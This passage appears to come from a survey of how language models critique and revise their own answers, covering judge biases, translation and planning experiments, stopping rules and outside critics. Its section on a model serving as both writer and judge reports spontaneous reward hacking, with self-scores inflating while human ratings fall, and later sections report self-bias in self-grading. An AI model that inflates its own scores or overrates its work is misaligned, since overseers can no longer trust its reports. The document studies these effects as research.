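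Researchers can also hold the substance of an answer fixed and vary its surface, as in the earlier test that added an apology to one of two identical answers. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) does this by placing notes before or after an answer. Another option is to pad an answer without adding content, to measure how much a judge rewards length alone.

Blind human ratings avoid the quirks of a model judge, but they have limits. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave up on having people compare the revisions because the answers were long, the errors small and the topics specialised.

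### When a judge rewards polish

Anthropic's preference models use a scale on which people should prefer an answer about 62% of the time if it scores half a point higher than another. If smoother wording raises the score by half a point, a rewrite that changes no facts will look like a clear improvement.

Length can affect a judge's preference, but the direction varies by judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of five judges preferred longer answers even when the extra text was filler, while Claude leaned towards shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All five usually preferred the longer answer when the shorter one had lost real content.

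The scorers used in training vary in the same way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five reward models chose the correct solution to grade-school word problems. One, based on the older DeBERTa model, did so 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was the wordy one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise, one of them by 25 points. A reviser that pads its answers could therefore seem to improve under one scorer and to get worse under another.

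Polish can also hide an error that a judge can otherwise detect. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro an original answer and a copy with one planted error, it preferred the original about 98% of the time. But as described earlier, the same judge often failed to choose a revision that had fixed such an error over one that hadn't.

The errors in that comparison may have been unusually subtle, since Gemini 3 Flash had missed them unaided, but subtlety can't explain most of the failures. The judge failed to prefer the corrected revision in 93 of 205 cases, yet it overlooked only a few dozen errors in the whole set when little else differed between the answers. Differences in wording are therefore the more likely cause.

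A second round of revision made this worse. The researchers took the revisions that still had the error and revised them again, both with and without feedback. In 123 cases, only the version with feedback fixed the error, and the judge preferred that version in only 34.2% of them.

### Nine models revising literary translations

Translation suits this question because mistranslation and clumsy wording are different errors, and professionals know how to mark both. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine models, ranging from Qwen2.5-14B to GPT-5.2, translate literary texts in seven language pairs and revise their translations up to four times. The most reliable method was to translate a long passage at once, then revise it sentence by sentence with a plain request for a better version.

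Professional translators marked errors in texts from four models without knowing which system had written each one. The table gives the scores for each model's draft and revision. Higher scores mean fewer or less serious errors.

| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.1 → 31.3 | 58.8 → 61.8 | 84.4 → 88.9 | 76.4 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.8 → 46.2 | 73.8 → 71.5 | 88.8 → 91.0 | 79.7 → 84.3 |
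| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.6 → 53.4 | 72.9 → 72.3 | 91.4 → 93.0 | 81.7 → 88.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.8 → 50.4 | 77.5 → 76.3 | 92.0 → 92.7 | 75.6 → 82.1 |

Every model's translations improved overall after revision, but accuracy fell slightly for three of the four. Accuracy had room to improve, since every draft scored lower on it than on fluency. Most of the improvement measured by an automatic judge was in fluency. The professional evaluators saw larger gains in style and terminology for the three stronger models.

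Accuracy sometimes improved. In a separate test, translators compared DeepSeek-V3's drafts with its final revisions. They preferred the revision's fluency in 76.5% of passages and the draft's in 2.0%. On accuracy, they preferred the revision in 37 of the 40 Spanish passages where they had a preference, but in only 14 of 27 German ones. The Spanish drafts may have had more mistakes to fix, or smoother Spanish may have seemed more accurate.

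The models did not revise by finding and fixing mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 changed about a fifth of its words and was no more likely to change those it had translated with low confidence. The professionals found smaller overall gains in all four models when the model listed its errors before revising. DeepSeek-V3 listed 1,921 errors, while the automatic judge found 643, and only 9% of the errors DeepSeek-V3 listed matched the judge's by type.

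Revisions drifted towards the reviser's own style. When Qwen2.5-14B revised DeepSeek-V3's translations, the translations' automatic score fell from 85.7 to 75.9 in one round, towards the 64.8 that Qwen's own translations scored. A reviser that corrected only real mistakes would have left most of the stronger model's work unchanged. When DeepSeek-V3 revised Qwen's translations, their score rose from 64.8 to 83.1.

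The probabilities that DeepSeek-V3 assigned to its own texts are weaker evidence of this drift. After four rounds, the average probability per token was about 6% higher when the model treated the revision as ordinary text, but about 16% lower when it treated it as a translation of the source. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that revision favours natural wording over faithfulness. But the model had written the draft by always choosing the most probable next token given the source, so almost any edit would have lowered the probability of the text as a translation.

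Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, compare these results to Huang and colleagues' finding that models largely can't correct their own reasoning. The comparison fits accuracy, but the translations did improve overall. People seem to revise more selectively than models. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that people changed their answers less often, and that a larger share of their changes helped. The models' changes helped about as often as they did harm.

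### The superficial hypothesis

Something similar may happen when models revise offensive text. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, studied Mistral-7B, a small model without safety training. They gave it prompts that tend to produce toxic language and repeatedly told it to make its answer less toxic. The answers' toxicity scores fell over several rounds.

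In one example, the model wrote that US Soccer had suspended goalkeeper Hope Solo for calling Sweden's team "a bunch of cowards". In the next version, it kept that sentence and added that many people had found the remark toxic and that Solo had apologised. It then added another sentence about the suspension. The researchers saw a similar pattern in 87% of 300 sampled prompts. Adding harmless sentences probably lowers a score for the whole text even when the insult stays.

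The example is imperfect, because a good editor might well keep a quoted insult in a news report. The apology is more worrying, because an attempt to fix the tone also changed the substance by adding a factual claim with no basis in the first version.

Liu and colleagues also examined the model's internal activations. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic text, used it to find a direction in the activations associated with toxicity, and measured how closely each layer matched that direction. On a scale from 0 to 2, the revision instructions moved the result only from about 1.03 to 0.98. From this and similar tests on stereotypes, they proposed that moral self-correction is superficial, meaning that the instructions lead the model to a more acceptable answer by a shortcut, without the model identifying or removing what was wrong.

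The evidence came from one small model, and it is hard to call a shift small without knowing how large a genuine correction would be. Later work supports part of the hypothesis. In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that when models had successfully corrected stereotyped answers, they correctly identified the stereotype only 63% to 67% of the time, on a yes/no question where guessing would be right half the time. Fine-tuning small models on text that described how to act fairly helped them correct themselves, while sentences that named the stereotype mostly hindered self-correction.

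Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a clearer internal change. They measured how six models' activations differed between a draft and its revision, then compared this shift with a direction computed separately from toxic and non-toxic text. The shift aligned with that direction far more closely than random directions did, and more closely than the shift from an instruction only to be more concise. The shift also affects what the models write, since adding it to a model's activations during a first answer, with no instruction to revise, reduced toxicity more than the instruction itself did in all six models.

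This weakens the claim that little changes inside the model, but it doesn't show that the model recognises harm, because the same method can also make text more toxic. When Lee and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to make its mostly harmless text toxic, the text's average toxicity score rose from 0.02 to 0.78 in one round. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a single immoral instruction immediately pushed the activations towards toxicity, even after several rounds of moral ones. The models seem to follow the latest instruction, whether or not it is moral.

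Toxicity scores also need careful interpretation. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the prompt began with the narrator punching a child. The revision kept that opening, but the toxicity score fell from 0.98 to 0.001 because the model rewrote the rest as a sympathetic description of the victim's fear. A developer who trains on revisions keeps only the text, so whether the harmful content remains matters most.

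### When the wording is the fault

Sometimes a change of wording is what an answer needs. Replacing the insult in a rude reply removes the rudeness. Clumsy prose is a defect in a translated novel, which is why the professionals' overall ratings rose for all four models even where accuracy slipped. Rewording a correct explanation can help a student who couldn't follow it. Fixing the format can also help, even if the reasoning hasn't improved, because software can't use an answer it can't read.

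*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) had models repeatedly revise scientific abstracts and reports that the abstracts became clearer, more concise and better in style without losing technical meaning. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) compared document revisions by Gemini, Claude and GPT models and found that users' preferences depended on editing style as well as correctness.

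Training on such revisions could teach a model to write better but would do little to improve its factual accuracy. A developer therefore has to decide which fault the revisions should fix before choosing how to score them.

A model needs to know what a text is supposed to say even when it is only improving the wording. Tan and colleagues tested this by telling DeepSeek-V3 to polish its translations without seeing the original, while keeping the meaning. Fluency rose by 2.0 points and accuracy fell by 3.8. When the model could see the original, fluency rose by 2.6 points and accuracy fell by 0.2.

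## Experiments with many rounds of revision

A developer can repeat the critique-and-revision loop as many times as the budget allows. Later rounds may catch errors that earlier ones missed, or they may make more good answers worse. The break-even formula gives a first prediction of which will happen.

### Where repeated revision leads

Suppose the repair rate r and the damage rate d stay the same in every round. If aₜ is the accuracy after t rounds, then

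aₜ₊₁ = aₜ(1 - d) + (1 - aₜ)r

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage cancel out, which happens at the limit

L = r/(r + d)

Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 - r - d, so

aₜ = L + (1 - r - d)^t × (a₀ - L)

With r = 0.20 and d = 0.02, the limit is 0.20/0.22, or about 0.91, and each round closes 22% of the remaining distance to that limit. The table shows two models that revise equally well but start from different scores.

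| Accuracy at the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.4% | 87.8% | 90.0% |
| 95.5% | 94.5% | 92.2% | 91.3% |

The limit doesn't depend on the starting score. It is also the accuracy at which a single round breaks even, because r/d > a/(1 - a) is equivalent to a < r/(r + d). If the rates are constant and the first round lowers accuracy, every later round lowers it further.

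The score can stay steady while many individual answers change. Once it levels off in this example, 909 of 1,000 answers are right, but each round still makes about 18 right answers wrong and corrects about 18 others.

Yang and colleagues tested the formula over five rounds with eight models on eight sets of questions, though not in every combination. They estimated r and d from one round and used them to predict the rest of the curve. The measured accuracy followed the prediction closely. For Llama3-8B, r and d stayed nearly constant, and accuracy ended at the same level whether they set the starting score to 0%, 100% or something in between.

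The limit depends on the prompt. When the researchers used "Are you sure?" with Llama3-8B on GSM8K, accuracy fell round by round towards a limit below its starting score. Accuracy climbed towards 100% when they stopped revising each answer once it was correct, as the early studies with an answer key had done.

### Why real rates change

Yang and colleagues showed the model only its latest answer in each round, whereas many revision methods keep the whole conversation. Even without the earlier conversation, there is reason to expect the repair rate to fall over the rounds, because the model fixes the easy errors first.

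Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers. It can never fix 50 of them, and in each round it has a 40% chance of fixing each of the others that is still wrong. On average, it fixes 20 of the 100 in the first round (20%), 12 of the remaining 80 in the second (15%) and about 7 of the remaining 68 in the third (11%). Because this rate falls, a calculation that assumes the first-round rate stays constant would overestimate how many answers the model eventually fixes.

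Programming tasks show this kind of decline. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4 fixed almost nothing more by its third debugging attempt, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was still solving problems on its fifth. Its explanation is that a stronger model fixes what it can early on, leaving few solvable problems for later.

The growing conversation may also make the model worse at revising. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, found that most of the 18 models they tested lost 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. They then cleared the conversation partway through and restarted the model from the original problem, keeping the total at six attempts. All nine models tested this way did better with at least one of the two restart times. With a restart, Llama-3.1-8B solved 82.3% of the problems,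 up from 72.6%.

This fits the earlier finding that weak models often repeat a failed draft word for word while it remains in the conversation. But some of the gain may come simply from sampling a new answer, and the researchers chose the restart times using results on the same problems.

The damage rate can also change between rounds, so the first revision may be a poor predictor of the second. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scored answers to hard problems against checklists averaging about ten items. In its first revision, DeepSeek's R1 lost 6% of the checklist items it had met and gained 3% of those it had missed. In its second, it lost 43% and gained 14%. R1 also wrote about 70% less reasoning after its first answer and did much less checking, which may be why it lost so much.

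### Ten rounds of planning

The best evidence that many rounds of revision can help comes from planning puzzles. In Blocksworld, a model must list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. Every move has explicit conditions, such as the rule that a hand can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had models write a plan and then check it one move at a time. For each move, the model listed its conditions, decided whether they held, and wrote out the resulting arrangement. If it judged the plan wrong, it tried again with its failed plans and critiques in its context. It stopped when it approved a plan or after ten rounds.

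In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro's first plan picked up a block that had another on top of it. The second plan made the same mistake with a different block. The third reached the goal by its sixth move but then added an impossible move. The fourth lifted a block and put it back, which was pointless but allowed, and the model correctly approved the plan.

The table gives Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy. In the last column, a program that checks plans exactly replaced the model's own critique.

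| Task | One plan | Self-critique | Exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Delivering packages | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Delivering packages, harder | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Moving through rooms, harder | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |
| Blocksworld with misleading names | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |

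Much of the gain came in the first round, but accuracy kept rising afterwards. On the smaller Blocksworld puzzles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2, a smaller open model, improved a little on package delivery and not at all on Blocksworld.

Voting among several critiques of the same plan improved accuracy further. On 1,000 validation puzzles, accuracy was 79.7% with one critique per plan, 84.5% with two and 84.6% with five. A tied vote counted as a rejection, so with two critiques both had to approve. Most of the benefit therefore came from making approval harder. This fits the researchers' finding that the critic mostly erred by approving invalid plans and very rarely by rejecting valid ones.

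Each puzzle took about 6 model calls with one critique, 12 with two and 14 with five. The researchers didn't test what the same number of fresh plans would have achieved.

These results seem to contradict earlier work. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) found that self-critique did worse than an exact checker and attributed this to the model's poor checking. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4. According to Bohnet and colleagues' report of its figures, self-critique raised Blocksworld accuracy from 40% to 55%, while an exact checker raised it to 87%. When the problems used misleading names, self-critique lowered accuracy from 4% to 0%.

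Part of the disagreement is about degree, since the exact checker usually did better in the 2025 study too. Much of the rest comes from the prompts. When Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the earlier study's critique prompts, with puzzles in ordinary language, accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 19.2%. With the puzzles in a formal planning language and step-by-step reasoning, it rose from 39.2% to 65.0%. Their own prompt also stopped helping when they removed the instruction to verify each move, and accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 57.5%.

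The same model can therefore gain nothing or nearly 30 points from repeated self-critique, depending on whether the prompt makes it carry out the check. Planning suits this approach, as the SAT puzzles did, because answers can be checked mechanically, which is not true of essays.

### When the writer is also the judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, ran a similar loop on 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and wrote feedback, and another copy edited the essay, five times in all. Three people rated each version without seeing the other versions, using the same written criteria as the model.

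When GPT-3.5 was both writer and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without improving at what the score is meant to measure. No training took place, so the effect arose entirely within the conversation.

Human ratings kept rising along with the judge's scores only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, they levelled off after one edit or got worse. As in the translation experiment, revision improved the surface more reliably than the substance.

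A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that was given only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the shared history, not simply from how the model scores essays. When the writer and the judge were given different amounts of the earlier conversation, the judge's scores no longer differed significantly from the human ones, though with 23 essays per condition the test could have missed a moderate difference. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so, and the human ratings of its later essays went up.

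Both models are now old, and the closest recent counterpart involves training instead of repeated editing. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B on GSM8K problems with the model's own verdicts as the reward. In one run, the share of answers it approved rose from 65% to 81%, while accuracy went from 24.2% to 23.4%. The approval rate rose in three of five runs, and accuracy hardly changed in any. Qwen3-4B also came to approve more of the wrong answers. When the reward came from a checker that first solved the problem without seeing the answer, approvals stayed in line with accuracy, but accuracy still didn't improve.

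### Rewording without progress

Models can also stop changing their answers after repeated revision. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash revise their own answers ten times on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflective writing tasks. DeVilling measured change by edit distance, the share of the text that differs from the previous version.

Half of the 144 revision sequences had an outside check. In those without one, the change per round fell 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The drop was largest for Claude 3 Haiku (84%) and smallest for Gemini (37%). Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly.

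In the other sequences, the models received one outside check, such as a calculation or a verified fact, at round three. The change per round rose from 0.148 before the check to 0.190 just after it, and the models kept making some changes in later rounds.

A model that has found the right answer should stop changing it, so shrinking edits are not in themselves a failure. DeVilling replies that edits to wrong answers also shrank. A more serious problem is that the prompt told models to improve or correct the answer without adding new information, which invites rewording. The paper also reports that the outside check increased the amount of change, but it does not report that more answers became correct.

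The planning study is a clear counterexample to DeVilling's conclusion that reflection can't make progress without outside contact. A model given only the puzzle's rules raised its accuracy by over 30 points on some tasks. Both results fit the narrower claim that repeated revision stalls when the model has no way to test its answer. This claim also suggests another way the many-round formula can fail. If the model stops making real changes, r and d both fall towards zero, and accuracy stays where it is instead of approaching r/(r + d).

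Lee and colleagues found similar stalling in much stronger models. They gave 34 models up to five turns on 1,000 problems, including law exams, essays and mathematics, and counted an answer as passing only if it met every item on a checklist. Without feedback, no model's pass rate rose by more than 2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%. When given feedback naming the items it had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4%.

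Showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the graders' checklist, without saying which items it had missed, raised its score to 75.8%. Much of the models' shortfall therefore came from not knowing what the graders wanted, which the original question often didn't state and rereading couldn't reveal. Law was a partial exception, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points unaided.

### When to stop

A loop that always requires another revision will eventually damage good answers. This happened in the four-round theft example, and GPT-4's arithmetic accuracy fell further in its second round. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) measured this damage in code written by models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. In one setup, forced revision broke more programs than it fixed in each of three rounds, with net losses of 6, 7 and 22 programs. When the loop stopped as soon as a program ran successfully, the number of solved problems rose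 with each round, because the reviser never changed code that already worked.

The opposite fault is a critic that approves too soon, since an approved error is never revised. Suppose a critic always approves right answers but also approves 20% of wrong ones, and each revision fixes a wrong answer 30% of the time. Even with unlimited rounds, about 45 of every 100 initially wrong answers will be approved while still wrong. If approval requires two independent favorable critiques, the false approval rate falls to 4% and only about 12 of every 100 will be approved while still wrong.

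Real critiques are not independent. These invented rates happen to match the planning result with one critique, where accuracy rose from 56% to 80%. With two critiques, they predict about 95%, but Bohnet and colleagues measured 84.5%. Two critiques of the same plan probably often miss the same mistake, and some puzzles are too hard for the model however often it tries.

Models also tend to stop early when they can choose when to stop. In Lee and colleagues' test, most stopped around the third or fourth turn with the checklist unfinished. *RubricRefine* (2026) describes a method for tool-using models that stops when a checker gives full marks, and about 90% or more of tasks ended by the second round. Nearly all of those had full marks, but this follows from the stopping rule and is little evidence that the answers were right.

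*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives a stopping rule from the many-round limit. Let b be the probability that the current answer is right, r the probability that a revision fixes a wrong answer, and d the probability that it breaks a right one. One more revision changes b by (1 - b)r - bd, so the loop should stop once b reaches r/(r + d). The method uses the critic's votes only to estimate b.

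With r = 0.20 and d = 0.02, the loop should stop when b reaches about 0.91. Suppose 80% of drafts are right, and the critic approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. One approval raises b to 0.92, so the loop stops. If the critic instead approves 50% of wrong answers, one approval raises b only to 0.88, and the model should revise despite the approval. A second approval would raise b to 0.93, which is enough to stop.

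In a deliberately difficult GSM8K test, this rule achieved accuracy 60.6 points higher than five forced rounds of revision did, using 0.72 revisions on average. That comparison overstates the rule's advantage, because the damage rate reached about 94% in some runs and almost any rule that stopped early would have beaten forced revision. The method also needs up to 300 revisions with known results to estimate r and d, and it assumes that repeated votes are independent. When the critic can barely tell right from wrong answers, the researchers recommend a simpler rule that keeps the current answer unless a new one beats it by a clear margin of votes.

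Other stopping rules use cost or the text itself. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) weighs the expected improvement from another round against the price of the model call. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) describes a rule that stops when successive outputs stabilise. This saves money, but wrong answers also stabilised in DeVilling's experiment.

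An outside check is the most reliable signal for when to stop revising, provided it tests the right thing. It can help correct errors only if the model is also able to use its feedback. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) tested a model that repeatedly redraws a box around an object in a picture. The model made no use of the correct box when shown it, and didn't reject a wrong one.

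## Critiques from the model itself, another model or a tool

A person, a second model or a program can decide when the revision loop should stop, and can also supply the critique that the original model uses to revise. With an outside critic, one model no longer does all the work, which is the main attraction of self-critique, so the critic has to provide something the model lacks.

### What an outside critic adds and costs

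Another model or a tool can contribute knowledge that the model being critiqued doesn't have. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model's own feedback can't identify information the model lacks.

A critic with no extra knowledge can still help if it makes different mistakes from the model it critiques. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models find errors in reasoning about sound recordings, reports that only two models judged their own reasoning better than that of other models. Some of the strongest critics were much worse at judging their own.

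Critics also notice different things depending on how they examine a draft. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) compared comments on model-built websites. People and software agents that used the sites commented most on search and its results, while people who wrote out their feedback concentrated on filters, sorting and the checkout.

A single model can provide some of this variety, though. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that the problems raised in two reviews by the same model overlapped by only 52.2%. A developer who adds a second model should therefore compare the results with those from asking the first model twice.

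An outside critic also avoids any bias a model has toward its own draft, but it's less clear how much this helps. Models accepted valid fixes to their own text about as readily as other models did, although they were lenient when rating their own harmful actions later in the same conversation.

The main drawback is that the reviser may be unable to carry out the advice. Kim and colleagues describe how even a valid critique can fail because it is too abstract or difficult for the reviser, or because it is so easy that it produces only superficial edits. A critic much stronger than the reviser risks the first problem, as happened with the martial-arts story.

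If an outside model writes the revision as well as the critique, the revision will differ from the draft in vocabulary, length and style as well as in the criticized flaw. A preference pair made from the two then no longer isolates what the model should learn. If the outside model only writes the critique and the original model revises, the revision stays closer to the original model's own writing.

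### The same reviser with different critics

*CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) held the reviser fixed and changed the source of the feedback. It used two revisers, InternLM2 with 20 billion parameters and the older Llama 2 with 70 billion. The table gives the share of mathematics and code answers that were correct after revision.

| Reviser | Feedback from Llama 2 (70B) | Feedback from InternLM2 (20B) | Human-checked feedback |
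|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 (20B) | 7.2% | 10.3% | 50.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 5.3% | 12.5% | 42.3% |

InternLM2, the smaller model, was the better critic for both revisers. Llama 2 corrected more than twice as many answers with InternLM2's feedback as with its own, so a developer can't choose a critic by size alone.

The large gap between the models' feedback and the human-checked feedback is mostly due to access to the correct answers. On these tasks, GPT-4 drafted the human-checked feedback with the correct answers in view, and people then reviewed and corrected it. Even with this feedback, the revisers failed on about half the answers or more, consistent with the earlier finding that models may ignore even correct feedback.

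The answers came from a mixture of models, so neither reviser was specifically correcting its own work. The experiment therefore compares good critics with poor ones more than it compares self-critique with critique by others. Averaged over the models tested, revisers got 13.0% of the mathematics and code answers right with feedback they had written themselves, 14.4% with no feedback, and 43.7% with the human-checked feedback. Their own feedback helped a little on open-ended tasks such as translation and chat, where GPT-4 scored the revisions 5.48 out of 10, compared with 5.16 without feedback.

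In an earlier experiment, Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIQUELLM*, had ChatGPT revise its own answers to a set of Chinese-language questions using critiques from three sources. GPT-4 then scored the results out of 10, with a reference answer for comparison.

| Source of the critique | All questions | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 6.39 | 5.32 |
| ChatGPT itself | 6.30 | 5.05 |
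| GPT-4 | 6.55 | 4.46 |
| A 6-billion-parameter model trained to write critiques | 6.53 | 5.14 |

Outside critics improved the answers and self-critique made them slightly worse, but the differences were small. GPT-4 was the judge, and it may have favoured revisions that followed its own critiques or those of a small model trained on critiques it wrote. On logic questions every critic made the answers worse, and GPT-4 did so the most. Judging from the averages, there were only about 22 logic questions, so the order of the critics there means little. The researchers did find misleading criticism of the reasoning when they read the small model's failures.

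In some work on code, a second model revises the draft as well as critiquing it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models gained only modestly from repairing their own programs because their feedback was poor. The largest gains came when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's draft. These gains do not show that repair is better than having the stronger model write the program from the start.

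### An independent critic with the same starting point

An outside critic can start as a copy of the model it criticises, rather than a stronger model or one from another company. In *ProCrit*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL to detect sarcasm in posts that combine text and an image, such as "what a perfect day" above a photo of a traffic jam in the rain. One copy drafted and revised an analysis of the post, and the other criticised it.

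The critic was first trained to imitate feedback from a stronger model, then trained with reinforcement learning. It earned a point for a repair, when its advice led the reviser from a wrong verdict to the right one, and lost a point for damage, when its advice led the reviser from right to wrong. It received nothing if the advice made no difference. A second reward encouraged the critic to give high scores to correct drafts and low scores to wrong ones.

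The table gives accuracy for one fixed reviser on two versions of a dataset from Twitter.

| How the model revised | Cleaned dataset | Original dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Alone, with no critique | 79.0% | 80.2% |
| With the critic after imitation only | 82.9% | 81.9% |
| With the critic after reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 82.6% |

On the 2,409 posts in the cleaned test set, revising alone left the model with about 84 fewer right answers, while revising with the fully trained critic left it with about 36 more. Training the critic by imitation helped only slightly, so most of the improvement came from training it on how its advice affected this reviser.

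This is good evidence that unguided revision is risky and that a trained critic can reverse the loss. It is weaker evidence about self-critique, because the model revising alone didn't write a critique. That model had also learned to revise using the critic's comments, so it was at a disadvantage without them. The critic's rewards depended on the correct labels, so its advantage came as much from extra training on right answers as from independence.

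The critic's advice also failed to carry over to Reddit posts, where accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.7% after critiqued revision. The reviser caught more of the sarcastic posts (93.7%, up from 91.4%), but a smaller share of the posts it labelled sarcastic really were (75.7%, down from 79.2%). A critic that has learned to look for missed sarcasm will reduce accuracy where sarcasm is rarer, and this set had a slightly smaller share of sarcastic posts.

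### Self-bias over ten rounds

A model that is its own critic usually also decides whether its revision is better. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far such judgements drift from the truth. They defined self-bias as the average of

(the model's score for its own output) - (the output's true score)

so a positive number means that the model overrates its work. Six models translated sentences into English from languages such as Yoruba and Igbo, then criticised and revised their translations for ten rounds. Each translation started at 0 and lost 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, down to -25. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model scored it higher.

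A graduate student graded 50 of the Yoruba translations from three of the models, before revision and after ten rounds. The quality had not measurably improved, but the models gave their translations higher scores. GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points before revision and 14.6 after. Gemini's overrating rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9.

GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic as one about four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes. Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", but kept the mistake. Its own score for the translation rose from -11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at -11.

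Part of this growth would happen with any imperfect scorer, because the procedure keeps whatever scores highest. Suppose a model writes several equally good translations, and its score for each is equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 points too low. Scoring one translation gives the right answer on average. If the model writes two and keeps the one with the higher score, that score is too high three times out of four, so the average overrating is

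0.75 × 2 - 0.25 × 2 = 1 point

With eight translations it is almost 2 points. The researchers saw this pattern when models picked the best of their own samples, as they would if a developer used them to score their own outputs for best-of-N training data. Llama 2-7B overrated a single translation by 8.8 points and the one it scored highest out of 32 by 20.9.

Models also overrate their own output partly because they prefer their own style. GPT-4 and Gemini rated translations by a separate system too harshly. When they paraphrased those translations, the quality fell, but they rated the paraphrases more generously relative to their quality.

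Accurate outside feedback helped in another version of the experiment, where a program compared each translation with a human one and gave the model the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. GPT-4 fixed the mouse sentence almost completely in two revisions, and average quality rose steadily for all three models tested. However, the program relied on a human translation, which a developer usually won't have for new training prompts. Size also helped, as self-bias levelled off after about five rounds in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 but kept growing in the two smaller versions.

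### Why a critic goes stale

An accurate critic can become a poor one if it stays fixed while the model it criticises changes. As training removes the errors that the critic learned to recognise, its usual advice becomes redundant. Li and colleagues suspected this had happened to the outdated critic in their science simulations. Kim and colleagues note that the reviser may also become able to use advice that was previously too difficult, but a fixed critic won't adapt to offer it.

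In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed this by training a model in three rounds. In each round, a stronger model wrote critiques of the current model's wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers trained the current model on those critiques. They saved the model after each round and had every version critique every version's solutions. The table gives critique accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B.

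| Critic | Solutions from round 1 | Solutions from round 2 | Solutions from round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 model | 25.1% | 24.8% | 19.6% |
| Round 2 model | 31.5% | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| Round 3 model | 30.6% | 32.5% | 24.8% |

The later models were best at criticising solutions from the round before their own, which supplied their training examples. In the top row, accuracy fell from 25.1% to 19.6% when a critic that was not retrained criticised solutions from later rounds. Retraining brought accuracy back up to 24.8%, but for a second model, DeepSeekMath-7B, it recovered less than half of the loss. Every critic did worst on the newest solutions, so those were probably harder to criticise, even for a recent critic.

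To keep the critic from falling behind the author, Bao and colleagues trained one model to do both jobs, so the critic always judged the current model's solutions. For each problem, the model wrote a new solution, several critiques of it, and several corrections after each critique. A critique's reward was the share of its corrections that reached the right answer, minus one point if the critique faulted a right solution or approved a wrong one.

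On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored 71.3% on its first answers and 76.6% after critique and correction, which works out to a repair rate of 41% and a damage rate of 9%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 78.6% for this method on what appears to be the same test.) A model trained on critiques collected in rounds went from 72.7% to 74.6%, with rates of 26% and 7%. The joint method reached higher final accuracy because it repaired more answers, despite doing slightly more damage.

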